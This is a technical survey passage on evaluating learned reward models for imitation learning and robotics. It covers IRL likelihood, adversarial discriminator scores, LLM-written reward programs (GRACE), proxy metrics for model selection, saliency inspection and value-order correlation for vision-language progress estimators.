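Maximum-entropy IRL, the method that Fu and colleagues applied to language commands, provides the most exact version of the check. If actions have predictable outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return under the learned reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that is possible in the environment. The held-out score is the average of log P(τ) over the demonstrations set aside. A score of 0 would be perfect, and lower is worse.

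Dividing by Z stops a reward from fitting the demonstrations well just by giving everything a high score. Suppose a robot can shelve a red mug, shelve a blue mug or do nothing, and the expert always shelves the red one. One candidate reward gives 2 for shelving the red mug only, and another gives 5 for shelving either mug.

| Candidate reward | Expert's return | Held-out score, both mugs in the room | Held-out score, only the red mug in the room |
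|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for the red mug | 2 | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| 5 for any mug | 5 | −0.70 | −0.01 |

With both mugs present, the any-mug reward gives the expert a higher return but a lower likelihood, because shelving the blue mug would earn just as much. Without the blue mug, the any-mug reward gives the higher likelihood, because nothing in the room exposes its flaw and its higher return makes the expert's choice look more certain. Held-out likelihood can therefore favour the worse reward if the held-out scenes contain no wrong object to pick.

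Z is also hard to compute outside grids like those of Fu and colleagues, because nobody can sum over every motion of a robot arm. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, avoid the sum during training. They build the reward as a weighted sum of features, and raise a feature's weight if the feature is larger in the demonstrations than in trajectories from the current policy, or lower it if the feature is smaller. This fits the weights but doesn't produce a likelihood for a held-out demonstration.

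### Telling experts from others

Adversarial methods replace the likelihood with a classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the current policy's, while the policy learns to fool it. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer separate the two, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) builds the reward r into the discriminator:

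D(s) = exp(r(s)) / ( exp(r(s)) + π(a|s) )

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. D(s) is the estimated probability that the state came from an expert, and it exceeds 1/2 exactly when r(s) is greater than log π(a|s). The score of a reward is then

f(r) = E[ log D(s) ] over expert states + E[ log(1 − D(s)) ] over negative states

where the negative states come from anyone but the expert. The best possible score is 0. A discriminator that always answers 1/2 scores 2 × log(1/2), or about −1.39.

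A low score may mean that the reward has learned nothing, or that the negatives come from a policy that already behaves like the expert. Two rewards are comparable on this score only if researchers test them against the same negatives.

### Searching for a reward program

Sapora and colleagues use f(r) as the measure of fitness in GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code), an evolutionary search for a reward written as a Python program. It proceeds in three phases:

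1. A large language model (LLM) reads some of the trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. The LLM repeatedly rewrites programs from the current set, picking fitter ones more often. Its prompt contains the program, some states that the program misjudged, and the values it gave them. The fittest programs survive to the next generation.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains a policy on the best program. The policy's trajectories join the negatives, and the search resumes.

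The LLM gets no description of the environment. For the first test, Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels of BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They wrote three of the levels themselves so that the LLM could not have seen them. For each level, an optimal BabyAI solver produced about 500 expert trajectories, and an untrained agent produced about 500 negative ones. The search used eight expert and eight negative trajectories per level, and the rest formed the test set. Only the last state of an expert trajectory counted as positive, because an episode ends when the agent succeeds.

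The second test used AndroidControl, a dataset of people operating phone apps. The positive examples were 12 recordings of someone setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one. About 800 negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar. The search used 80% of the data, which left only about six expert recordings for testing.

Neither test used the third phase. The reward reached a fitness of 1.0 on both, in fewer than 100 generations in the multi-task setting. The formula for f(r) can't exceed 0, so the 1.0 must be an accuracy. Sapora and colleagues say that a reward with a fitness of 1.0 gives every expert state a higher value than the negative states. On BabyAI, eight expert trajectories were enough for a perfect result on the test set, and even one gave a useful reward.

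For four walking and hopping tasks in MuJoCo, they repeated the third phase ten times. They then compared policies trained on different rewards by their true return, averaged over five runs:

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
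| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The programs recovered between 77% and 97% of the return that the true reward produced. The Walker result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 576, so its difference from the GAIL and AIRL results means little. On Humanoid, the neural-network rewards did better than the programs. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the LLM struggled to reason about Humanoid's long lists of numbers.

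### Why a perfect score can mislead

On BabyAI, an untrained agent wandering around a grid is easy to tell from one that has solved the level, which makes the accuracy of 1.0 less impressive. With enough expert trajectories, accuracy reached 0.95 with only one negative trajectory, which suggests that the negatives added little information.

The errors that matter are subtler. In SortColors, one of the new levels, the agent must carry a red ball to the right-hand room and a blue ball to the left-hand one. Sapora and colleagues report that the search sometimes returned a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The negatives don't expose this mistake because an untrained agent will hardly ever pick up and drop both balls. On a level with two doors, the search often ignored the order in which the agent had to open them.

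Training a policy on a learned reward sometimes exposes mistakes that the reward's accuracy doesn't. On a level where the agent must open the door that matches a key, the learned reward had perfect accuracy, but policies trained on it succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. On SortColors, policies trained on either reward succeeded 0% of the time, so their failure doesn't show whether the learned reward was right.

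In the phone test, all the positives come from the clock app and all the original negatives from other apps, so a reward that only recognised the clock app would separate the two groups. The LLM could discard expert states it judged unnecessary, and GRACE treats discarded states as negatives. These would make the test harder, but the LLM chooses them itself.

Videos of robots contain many more such shortcuts. If a laboratory records all its demonstrations with one camera, in one kitchen, with the arm starting from the same position, a classifier can identify expert videos by the wallpaper. Held-out demonstrations from the same sessions share the wallpaper, so the shortcut also works on the test set. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of irrelevant features in simulated control tasks. Its reward, derived from a model that predicts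 the expert's next observation, performed about as well as GAIL under normal conditions and better when the observations contained features unrelated to the task.

Harder negatives help in some environments. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, trained a network to predict whether an agent can get from one state to another in a single step. The negative examples included random pairs of states, which were easy, and real steps in reverse, which were hard. Leaving out the hard ones made little difference on four of five MuJoCo tasks. On Humanoid, the most complex task, the average return dropped from 5,758 to 4,868 and the results became erratic.

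### Adding the learner's own attempts

Sapora and colleagues say the SortColors error is easy to fix by adding a relevant negative trajectory or by treating everything the learner does as negative. The second fix is the third phase of GRACE. A policy trained on the flawed reward would soon learn to drop the balls anywhere, which would provide the counterexample that the original data lacked.

The search selected the revised reward because it gives these trajectories low scores, so they are no longer held-out data. A fair test needs fresh rollouts from a policy trained on the revised reward, since that policy may exploit a new mistake in it.

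The labels also become less reliable as the policy improves. Even if the learner carries both balls to the right rooms, its trajectory counts as negative, which pushes the search towards rewards that recognise the expert's style instead of the finished task. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a partial remedy for neural-network rewards, in which the negatives include samples from the previous 20 rounds of policy training. This prevents the reward from overfitting to the current policy's samples and keeps older, presumably worse attempts among the negatives.

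GRACE's other remedy is to reshape the reward. A program that returns 100 on success and 0 otherwise can classify every state correctly while giving a learner no guidance before it succeeds. In the level with two doors, an agent trained on an early reward got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then gave the LLM full expert trajectories with the reward at every state, and instructed it to make the reward rise steadily along them. Agents trained on the reshaped reward learned faster and performed better by the end of training. The evidence that the new shape is better comes from those training curves, because the classification score doesn't measure shape.

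After this reshaping, a reward's rise along expert trajectories is no longer independent evidence of its quality, because the LLM wrote the reward to rise there. New expert trajectories can show whether the rise generalises, but not whether the reward falls when something goes wrong. Sapora and colleagues reshape a reward when it has good accuracy but fails to train a good policy. If they learn of the failure from the simulator's success rate, the decision to reshape still depends on the true reward.

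### New recordings, new instructions, new scenes

Researchers call data "held-out" whether they differ from the training set slightly or substantially. The smallest difference is a new recording of a known task in a known place. A new instruction may combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way, such as putting the red mug in the sink instead of on the shelf. In a new scene, the reward function has to recognise the mug and the shelf in a different room.

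Fu and colleagues separated some of these cases in 2019. They trained on 1,004 tasks and held out 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in the same houses. Another 173 tasks took place in houses that the reward network had never seen. For each task they calculated the best policy under the learned reward and recorded how often it carried out the command:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New houses |
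|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from maximum-entropy IRL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| GAIL discriminator used as a reward | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Network trained on the true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Policy trained to copy the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |

The IRL reward and the GAIL discriminator are tied on the training tasks and nearly tied on new tasks in known houses. They differ clearly only in new houses, so a test on familiar scenes would have missed most of the difference. Even the network trained on true rewards lost 20 points in the new houses, so some of the decline comes from difficulty recognising objects in unfamiliar rooms rather than from inferring the reward. The split doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scene, because the new houses also came with new tasks.

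One common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the destination even if it never put the object down. In the demonstrations, arriving and putting the object down always occur together, like colour and position in the mug example.

The IRL rewards were also hard to learn from. When Fu and colleagues replaced the exact calculation of the best policy with DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, success on the training tasks fell to 8.0%. DQN did no better with the true rewards, at 7.5%, because random exploration almost never reached the goal. Adding a shaping bonus to guide exploration raised success to 54.7% with the true rewards, but only to 12.9% with the IRL rewards. Fu and colleagues suggest that IRL rewards contain small fluctuations that mislead a learner that hasn't found the goal yet, but don't change the best route once a large reward at the goal is taken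 into account.

The researchers also relied on the true reward when choosing their network, because they compared nine designs by success rate. For seven of these, they also reported the success rate on new tasks. A developer with only demonstrations could not have compared the designs this way.

### Choosing a model without the true reward

Researchers who study learning from demonstrations usually choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by the true return, even though these methods are meant for tasks where the true reward is unknown. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) criticised this practice, but it persists. For example, *SynIL* (2026) tuned one setting of its reward estimate by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward.

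Hussenot and colleagues tested how well developers can choose an imitation algorithm's settings without seeing the true return. They trained more than 10,000 agents with three imitation algorithms on five locomotion tasks and four tasks with a simulated hand, sampling 100 combinations of settings for each algorithm and task. They then simulated developers who try 25 combinations, keep the one that scores best on a proxy metric, and only afterwards find out its true return.

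- **State divergence** measures how far the states that the agent visits differ from those in the demonstrations. It was the best proxy for all three algorithms, and it selected agents whose average return was similar to the demonstrator's.
- **Action error** is the mean squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's in the same recorded state. It did worse, which Hussenot and colleagues expected, since it ignores where the agent's actions lead.
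- **Random network distillation** uses the error of a network trained on expert states to detect unfamiliar ones. It worked well for locomotion but less well for the hand.
- **Imitation return** is the agent's return under its own learned reward. It performed poorly and was usually worse than action error.

The most important result for judging reward models is the last one, that a high score from the learned reward was weak evidence of a good policy. Hussenot and colleagues point out that an adversarial reward keeps changing during training, so a score of 500 may mean different things in different runs.

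Chiang and colleagues correct for shifts in the learned reward by dividing the agent's learned return by the return that the expert's demonstration gets from the same reward at the same moment. If the agent earns 400 when the expert earns 500, its relative return is 0.8. If the reward later shifts so that the agent earns 300 and the expert 310, the raw return has dropped but the relative return has risen to 0.97. On three of five MuJoCo tasks, the raw return rose and then fell, but the true return did not. The relative return followed the true return on all five.

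Hussenot and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether they calculated the metrics on training demonstrations or on held-out ones. This is not surprising, because their held-out demonstrations came from the same expert on the same task, the mildest kind of new data. The result doesn't show that testing on new scenes or instructions is unnecessary. State divergence is also harder to apply to robots with cameras, because it needs a meaningful distance between states, and the researchers used exact coordinates.

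Another option is to tune the settings on a similar task where the true reward is known. This did worse than choosing them by state divergence on the task itself, and sometimes failed badly. With settings chosen on Hopper, one adversarial method reached only 8% of the demonstrator's performance at opening a door with the simulated hand.

More recent experiments with robots confirm that closeness to the expert can rank policies in the wrong order. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) compared ways to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. On eight simulated tasks, action error on held-out demonstrations had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the true success rate, while the usual validation loss had a correlation of 0.52. But when the held-out data were successful rollouts with added noise, the validation loss's correlation fell to −0.47.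 On a real robot arm with one type of policy, both measures reversed the true ranking.

RACE makes two changes to the average error. It doesn't penalise deviations within the range of actions found at similar points in successful trajectories. It also multiplies the scores along a trajectory, so that a serious early mistake reduces the credit for every later step. If the third of ten steps scores 0.2 and the others score 1, the plain average is 0.92, while the average of the running products is 0.36. These changes raised the correlation to 0.83 on held-out demonstrations and 0.78 on the noisy rollouts.

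Kim and colleagues showed why the changes help by adding noise to a policy's actions. In one version they added mild noise to all actions, and in another they added stronger noise only while the robot aligned a lid with a box. Action error changed by about 2.5% in both. The mild noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1%, while the noise during alignment lowered them by 40 percentage points and 53%.

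RACE still has settings to choose. Its average correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with one shared set. Developers who have no success rates to tune against should expect a correlation closer to 0.69. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error. RACE ranks policies, not rewards, but a reward that measures average resemblance to an expert can also miss a single fatal mistake.

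### Looking inside the reward

Inspecting a learned reward function can catch errors that don't show up in any held-out demonstration. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur each region in turn and record how much the predicted reward changes. The researchers used the maps to form hypotheses about what the network might be doing, then tested them on images they altered by hand.

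Michaud and colleagues trained one network on the true rewards from a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal square. The correct rule compares the image before the move, which shows the goal, with the image after it, in which the agent covers the goal. But the map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the network returned 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the goal from the image, the output was close to 1. With two goals in the image and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative.

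On ordinary data from the grid world, this network closely matched the true reward, so it would have passed a held-out test. But Michaud and colleagues describe how it could fail if the world contained an object that deletes all goals, because the learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the network had learned to predict rewards from the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network used the ball instead. When the researchers removed the display from Seaquest, the predicted rewards became noisy.

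These findings don't predict how a policy will behave. In a grid world with two goals, the flawed network's output was wrong most of the time, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Without the score display, a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for the true reward. Saliency maps also give every change in output equal weight, even though swapping the values of the two best states can change which policy is best, while multiplying the whole reward by ten cannot. Michaud and colleagues warn that the techniques may miss problems and create a false sense of security.

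A reward function is easier to inspect when people can read it. Baimukashev and colleagues use between 10 and 20 weighted features for tasks where a comparable neural network has 609 parameters. On the running task HalfCheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward over 150 trajectories, although it was trained only on demonstrations. By changing the weight of one feature, they could also raise the trained agent's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17 or lower it to 0.09.

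A reader can follow the logic of GRACE's reward programs line by line. An early version of one BabyAI program gave the full reward whenever the target object was missing from view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. This is nearly the same mistake as in the grid world of Michaud and colleagues, but here the assumption is written in a code comment. A later version gives no reward in that case.

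The published reward for setting a phone timer has perfect accuracy on the test set, but reading the program reveals a flaw. It looks for digits in the instruction and assumes one minute if it finds none. If a user asks for a timer of "half an hour", the program will therefore give full reward for a one-minute timer. The test set would have caught this error only if someone had thought to include such an instruction.

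Comments in the code can be wrong too. In the program for Hopper, a comment labels one line as a bonus for negative values of the first feature, but the line adds twice the negative value to the reward, which lowers it. With a further penalty later in the program, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program penalizes the supposedly expert-like value more. The features have numbers instead of names, so readers must look up what the first one measures to know whether this matters.

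## Agreement with the order of frames in expert videos

Researchers can use time in an expert video as a proxy for task progress, which requires no extra labelling. When a person puts a mug on a shelf without setbacks, the task is further along after eight seconds than after three. Researchers can therefore check whether a reward model's scores rise in the order the frames were recorded. This check needs neither the true reward nor examples of bad behaviour, but a model that only counts frames passes it perfectly.

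### Value-order correlation

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, turned this check into a metric called value-order correlation (VOC). They assume that in an expert video of T frames, the true progress at frame t is t/T. VOC uses only the order that this implies. It ranks the frames by predicted score and by time, then computes the correlation between the two rankings, usually with Spearman's coefficient:

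VOC = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / ( n · (n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of frames, and each d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time. This form of the formula applies when no two frames have the same score. VOC is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the expert drops the mug after the third of six frames, picks it up again and finishes the task. A faithful model might return these scores:

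| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rank by score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Difference from rank by time | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so VOC is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. A function that returns the elapsed time without using the video's content gets a VOC of exactly 1.

Some papers use other coefficients. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) reports Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Chen and colleagues report Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients alongside VOC. For the six scores above, Pearson's coefficient is 0.77 and Kendall's is 0.60, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same coefficient.

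### Why GVL shuffles the frames

Ma and colleagues introduced VOC to evaluate GVL (Generative Value Learning), their method for getting progress scores from a vision-language model without training it. GVL gives the model 30 frames and the instruction, and asks for a completion percentage for each frame. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When given the frames in chronological order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, however well or badly the attempt went. Ma and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training VLMs on ordered videos. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so that the model has to estimate from each image how far the task has advanced. The first frame stays in place as a reference, because many videos are also plausible in reverse. VOC then compares the model's scores with the original order of the frames.

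GVL also depends on giving the model the frames together. On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, GVL's average VOC was 0.74, but it fell to −0.08 when the model scored one frame at a time.

Shuffling the frames made VOC more informative about failures, since successful and failed attempts had almost the same distribution of VOC without it. The shuffled failures spread across the whole range, because the VLM often couldn't recover the order of repetitive or irregular movements. On six simulated two-armed tasks, Ma and colleagues classified every attempt with a VOC above 0.5 as a success. This was correct 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they asked the VLM directly whether the attempt had succeeded.

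The method did worse on 250 harder household tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, with a median VOC of 0.12. The median rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other demonstration of the task, with its frames shuffled and each labelled with t/T.

### Are open models worse at judging progress?

*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios et al., 2025) repeated the GVL procedure with ten open models and three proprietary ones, using 50 episodes from each of four robot datasets and 15 frames per episode. The table shows the best VOC in each group when the prompt contained two worked examples.

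| Dataset | Best open model | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| nyu_door | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| berkeley_mvp | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| cmu_stretch | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| nyu_franka | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Budzianowski and colleagues say that open models reach about 60–70% of the proprietary models' scores, but in their table the ratio ranges from 85% on the easiest dataset to 34% on the hardest. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and the smallest scored close to 0. The benchmark also includes two unpublished datasets of electronics assembly, one performed by a person and the other by two robot arms. Without examples, the models did no better than chance on these datasets. With two examples, many scores were only between 0.1 and 0.3.

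Later results suggest that much of this gap came from the way GVL obtains its scores. Chen and colleagues' TOPReward uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" instead of asking it to write a percentage. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL had an average VOC of 0.22 on 33 robot datasets, while TOPReward reached 0.87. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, GVL scored 0.32 and TOPReward 0.94. The model evidently had much more information about frame order than its written percentages reflected.

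The comparison isn't entirely fair to GVL, though. TOPReward scores progressively longer portions of the video in their natural order, so clip length can reveal the passage of time, a cue that GVL removes by shuffling the frames. Chen and colleagues found that TOPReward's scores also depend on the instruction, so clip length can't be the whole explanation.

VOC also depends on other details of the set-up. Wrapping TOPReward's prompt in a standard chat format cut Qwen3-VL-8B's VOC from 0.95 to 0.50. Budzianowski and colleagues measured 0.41 for GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro on nyu_franka without examples, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 0.77 with the same method, model and dataset. The two groups used different numbers of episodes, and other settings may also have differed. Because VOC reflects the prompt and sampling as well as the model, small differences between papers mean little.

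### Sorting demonstration data

VOC's advantages are mostly practical. It requires no labels, only the assumption that the demonstrator succeeded. It ignores scale, so researchers can compare a model that returns values between 0 and 1 with one that returns log probabilities. It also takes few resources. Ma and colleagues scored 1,000 videos from 50 datasets without training any policies, and training them would have required access to many different robots.

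VOC can also be used in the other direction, to judge recordings with a model that researchers already trust. Ma and colleagues ranked robot datasets this way:

| Dataset | Content | Average VOC with GVL |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Human demonstrations | 0.74 |
| Dobb-E | Human demonstrations | 0.53 |
| Bridge | Human demonstrations | 0.51 |
| QT-Opt | Scripted or random robot movements | 0.19 |
| DROID | Household manipulation | −0.01 |
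| RoboNet | Scripted or random robot movements | −0.85 |

Scripted or random movements should show less order than demonstrations. Ma and colleagues found that the camera angle hid the robot or the object in many DROID videos. They also note earlier work in which leaving DROID out of a training mixture improved the resulting policy.

But the model, as well as the data, can cause a low VOC. VLAC, the pairwise progress model of Zhai and colleagues, had a VOC of 0.92 on DROID. It had trained on other DROID recordings, which probably helped, but the result shows that the frames contain enough information to recover most of their order. GVL's VOC of −0.85 on RoboNet is also strange, because random movement should produce a VOC near 0, and −0.85 means that GVL put the frames almost exactly backward.

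Budzianowski and colleagues applied the method to datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had uploaded to a public collection. In one, the instruction for a toy excavator was "Dig grass and dump in dump truck", and the predicted progress often fell during the episode. The instruction doesn't specify how much grass to move, so progress is hard to define. Another dataset asked the robot to move a vial to "another pocket" when there were several, and its VOC was very low. In a third dataset the overall VOC was high, but the curve of scores showed an unusual pattern of rises and falls in one of the 150 episodes, which the dataset's average would have hidden.

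A recording that contains a mistake and a recovery can be valuable for training even without a high VOC, because it shows a policy how to recover. A faithful model scored only 0.71 on the dropped mug. Budzianowski and colleagues describe a high VOC as necessary but not sufficient for good data, and "necessary" is too strong for such recordings.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether VOC predicts how useful a model's scores are. They trained policies on seven real-world tasks with a two-armed robot, once with all recorded actions weighted equally and once with more weight on actions that GVL associated with progress. The extra weight increased successes on four tasks, including handing over a banana, where VOC was 0.73 and successes rose from 5 to 7 out of 10. It reduced successes on the two tasks with the lowest VOC, including opening a drawer, where VOC was 0.09 and successes fell from 6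 to 4. Across the seven tasks, the rank correlation between VOC and the change in successes is 0.64, which is encouraging but weak evidence because each task had only ten trials.

### What a clock can pass

VOC on expert videos doesn't measure how a model scores failures, such as shelving the blue mug. Computing VOC on the failed attempts doesn't solve this, because the frames of a smooth attempt with the wrong mug are just as easy to put in order. When Chen and colleagues used GVL's VOC to separate 150 successes from 129 failures, it ranked a random success above a random failure about 73% of the time. TOPReward's dedicated success score did so 94% of the time with the same VLM.

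Schroeder and colleagues had a better measure of progress because they worked in a simulator, where they could calculate true progress from the distances between the gripper, the objects and their target positions. They inserted random actions into expert demonstrations of 27 kitchen tasks, which gave them 543 videos ranging from near-perfect to badly disrupted. On the near-expert videos, scores from GVL and from a version that kept the frames in order usually had a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 or more with true progress. On incomplete attempts, both methods' scores deviated much further from true progress. The ordered version's scores often rose steadily even when the robot stalled or undid some of its progress. When Schroeder and colleagues checked the frame descriptions for specific events, at least half of the events that the two methods reported had not occurred.

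The dropped mug shows another flaw in VOC, which lowers a model's score for correctly registering a setback. The penalty is small in longer videos. If a model scores ten consecutive frames out of 100 in reverse order, VOC falls only from 1 to 0.998. A developer comparing models on long videos would therefore see almost no difference between one that registers a brief mistake and one that misses it, and the small difference would favour the one that misses it.

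The test is also circular for models trained on time labels, because it measures how well they predict timestamps. ReWiND, Robometer and VLAC all learned from the timestamps of expert videos. Labels of t/T have a VOC of exactly 1, so a network that reproduces them on a new expert video will also get 1, whether or not elapsed time was a good measure of progress in that video. This is less of a problem for TOPReward and GVL without examples, because their underlying VLMs were not trained to predict the timestamps of robot videos.

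In their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues note that any score that rises with time will agree with the order of frames in an expert video. They designed their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to separate task completion from cues such as elapsed time. They also note that when a robot backs away from an object to get a better grip, a model trained on time labels can score the movement as progress whether or not it helps.

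### When the metric becomes the reward

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis et al., 2026) uses the same correlation to train both the reward model and the policy. It first fine-tunes a VLM to rank the shuffled frames of expert videos, using the Spearman correlation between the VLM's ranking and the true order as the training signal. It then freezes the VLM and, every 15 steps the agent takes, has it rank two different shuffles of the agent's most recent frames. The agent's only reward is the average correlation between these rankings and the true order.

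The agent earns a high reward when each frame looks further along than the one before. In the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap, a successful run received 0.77, while a character that walked back and forth received −0.04.

Policies trained with the correlation as their reward solved three Catrap levels 100%, 72% and 32% of the time. When an untrained VLM provided the rankings, they succeeded 47%, 0% and 4% of the time. Policies trained with a true reward for completing the level did so 50%, 7% and 20% of the time. These rates were presumably lower than with the correlation reward because an agent learns nothing from the true reward until it first succeeds. On a section of the platform game Kirby, however, the correlation reward produced a success rate of only 7%, compared with 40% for the true reward.

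After such training, a high VOC is no longer independent evidence for either the reward model or the policy. The first stage raised VOC above 0.9 on nearly all of its training videos. But a VLM trained on Catrap's second level, where it reached a VOC of 0.87, reached only 0.17 on the third level and 0.02 on the fifth. A VLM used outside its training level also gave 0.66 to a run in which the character walked into a dead end, nearly as much as it gave the successful run. In the simulated robot tasks of Meta-World, Maksyuta and colleagues found that the reward was sometimes high when the robot moved plausibly but failed.

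One experiment limited each episode to 15 steps, too few to finish the level. The reward rose steadily during training, but the success rate did not. Starting new episodes from the best final state reached so far solved this problem.

Ignoring scale is useful in a metric but a drawback in a reward. The reward is the same for a window in which progress goes from 0.1 to 0.2 as for one in which it goes from 0.1 to 0.9. In principle, an agent that takes 60 steps to finish can collect four full rewards, while one that finishes in 15 collects one.

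The length of the window matters too. Maksyuta and colleagues spliced together forward and reversed pieces of expert recordings, so that the robot repeatedly advanced and retreated. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising even though the robot made no net progress, probably because the VLM treats the oldest frame in each window as the starting point, so movement away from it in either direction can look like progress. With windows of three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell, and with longer ones the reward was close to zero. Their games experiments used a single intermediate window length that was not tuned for each task.

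*Rank2Reward* (2024) had already reported that policies could exploit a reward learned from frame order, and added a constraint to prevent this. Maksyuta and colleagues likewise got better results on Meta-World when they added a reward from a GAIL-style classifier, which favours behaviour that resembles the expert's.

### Playing the video backward

Reversing the video is one way to detect a reward function that only tracks elapsed time. For VLAC, Zhai and colleagues compute a value-reversed-order correlation (VROC), which is high if the scores fall as the video plays backward. A function that only tracks elapsed time has a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1, because its output rises whichever way the video plays. VLAC compares two images at a time and does not receive the playback time, so for VLAC the test mainly shows whether the model tends to rate the second image as an improvement regardless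 of what it shows.

Zhai and colleagues add a negative rate, the share of comparisons in which the model reports a loss of progress. In the example of the dropped mug, the faithful model reports one loss in five steps, a negative rate of 0.2, and the clock reports none. The following results are for the larger VLAC model, which received one reference demonstration with each test video:

| Videos | VOC | VROC | Negative rate |
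|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DROID | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| RT-1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| RoboFAC, successful attempts | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| RoboFAC, failed attempts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

VLAC was trained on other recordings from Bridge and DROID, but not on the remaining datasets. The gap between RoboFAC's successes and failures is good evidence that VLAC responds to more than the passage of time. The negative rate is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what it should be for the failed attempts. The rate also doesn't show whether the reported losses occurred at the right moments.

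VROC revealed a bias that VOC alone would not have shown. A version of VLAC trained without first-person videos of people had a VOC of 0.58 on EgoDex when given no reference demonstration, which looks respectable. But its VROC was −0.41, so it often predicted progress in the reversed videos too. Adding the first-person videos to the training data raised VROC to 0.48 but lowered VOC to 0.05.

Zhai and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, VOC-F1, calculated as 2 · VOC · VROC / (VOC + VROC). This works when both are positive, but not when one is negative. For example, values of 0.58 and −0.41 give a score of −2.8, and a perfect clock makes the denominator zero.

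Reversing the videos doesn't remove the circularity either, because VLAC also trained on reversed pairs, so VROC again tests a pattern the model learned to reproduce. A reversed expert video also contains only states the expert reached, which was Nie and colleagues' objection to reversed training clips. A network could therefore pass in both directions just by recognising the usual stages of a task from their appearance. *RoboValue* (2026) extends the idea with Cycle-VOC, which plays a recording forward and then backward, and Memory-VOC, which concerns similar-looking states with different histories.

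### Measuring the drop and the rebound

Another fix is to compute VOC only on recordings where its assumption holds and use other measures for the rest. *ProcVLM* (2026) computes VOC only on successful attempts. For failed ones, it compares the first frame at which predicted progress peaks with the point a person marked as the start of the failure. If an attempt goes wrong at frame 40 of 100, a predictor whose output simply rises with time peaks at frame 100, which is 60 frames too late.

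In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) study mistakes that the demonstrator corrects, using a model called ReTVL (Retry-Supervised Value Learning). For each retry, a person marks when the correction starts, for example when the gripper begins to realign after missing a block. Three annotators placed this moment within 0.19 seconds of one another on average. They agreed less on when the mistake had begun (0.51 seconds) and when the recovery was complete (0.66 seconds), so ReTVL uses only the start of the correction as a label. Annotation took about 43 seconds per recording.

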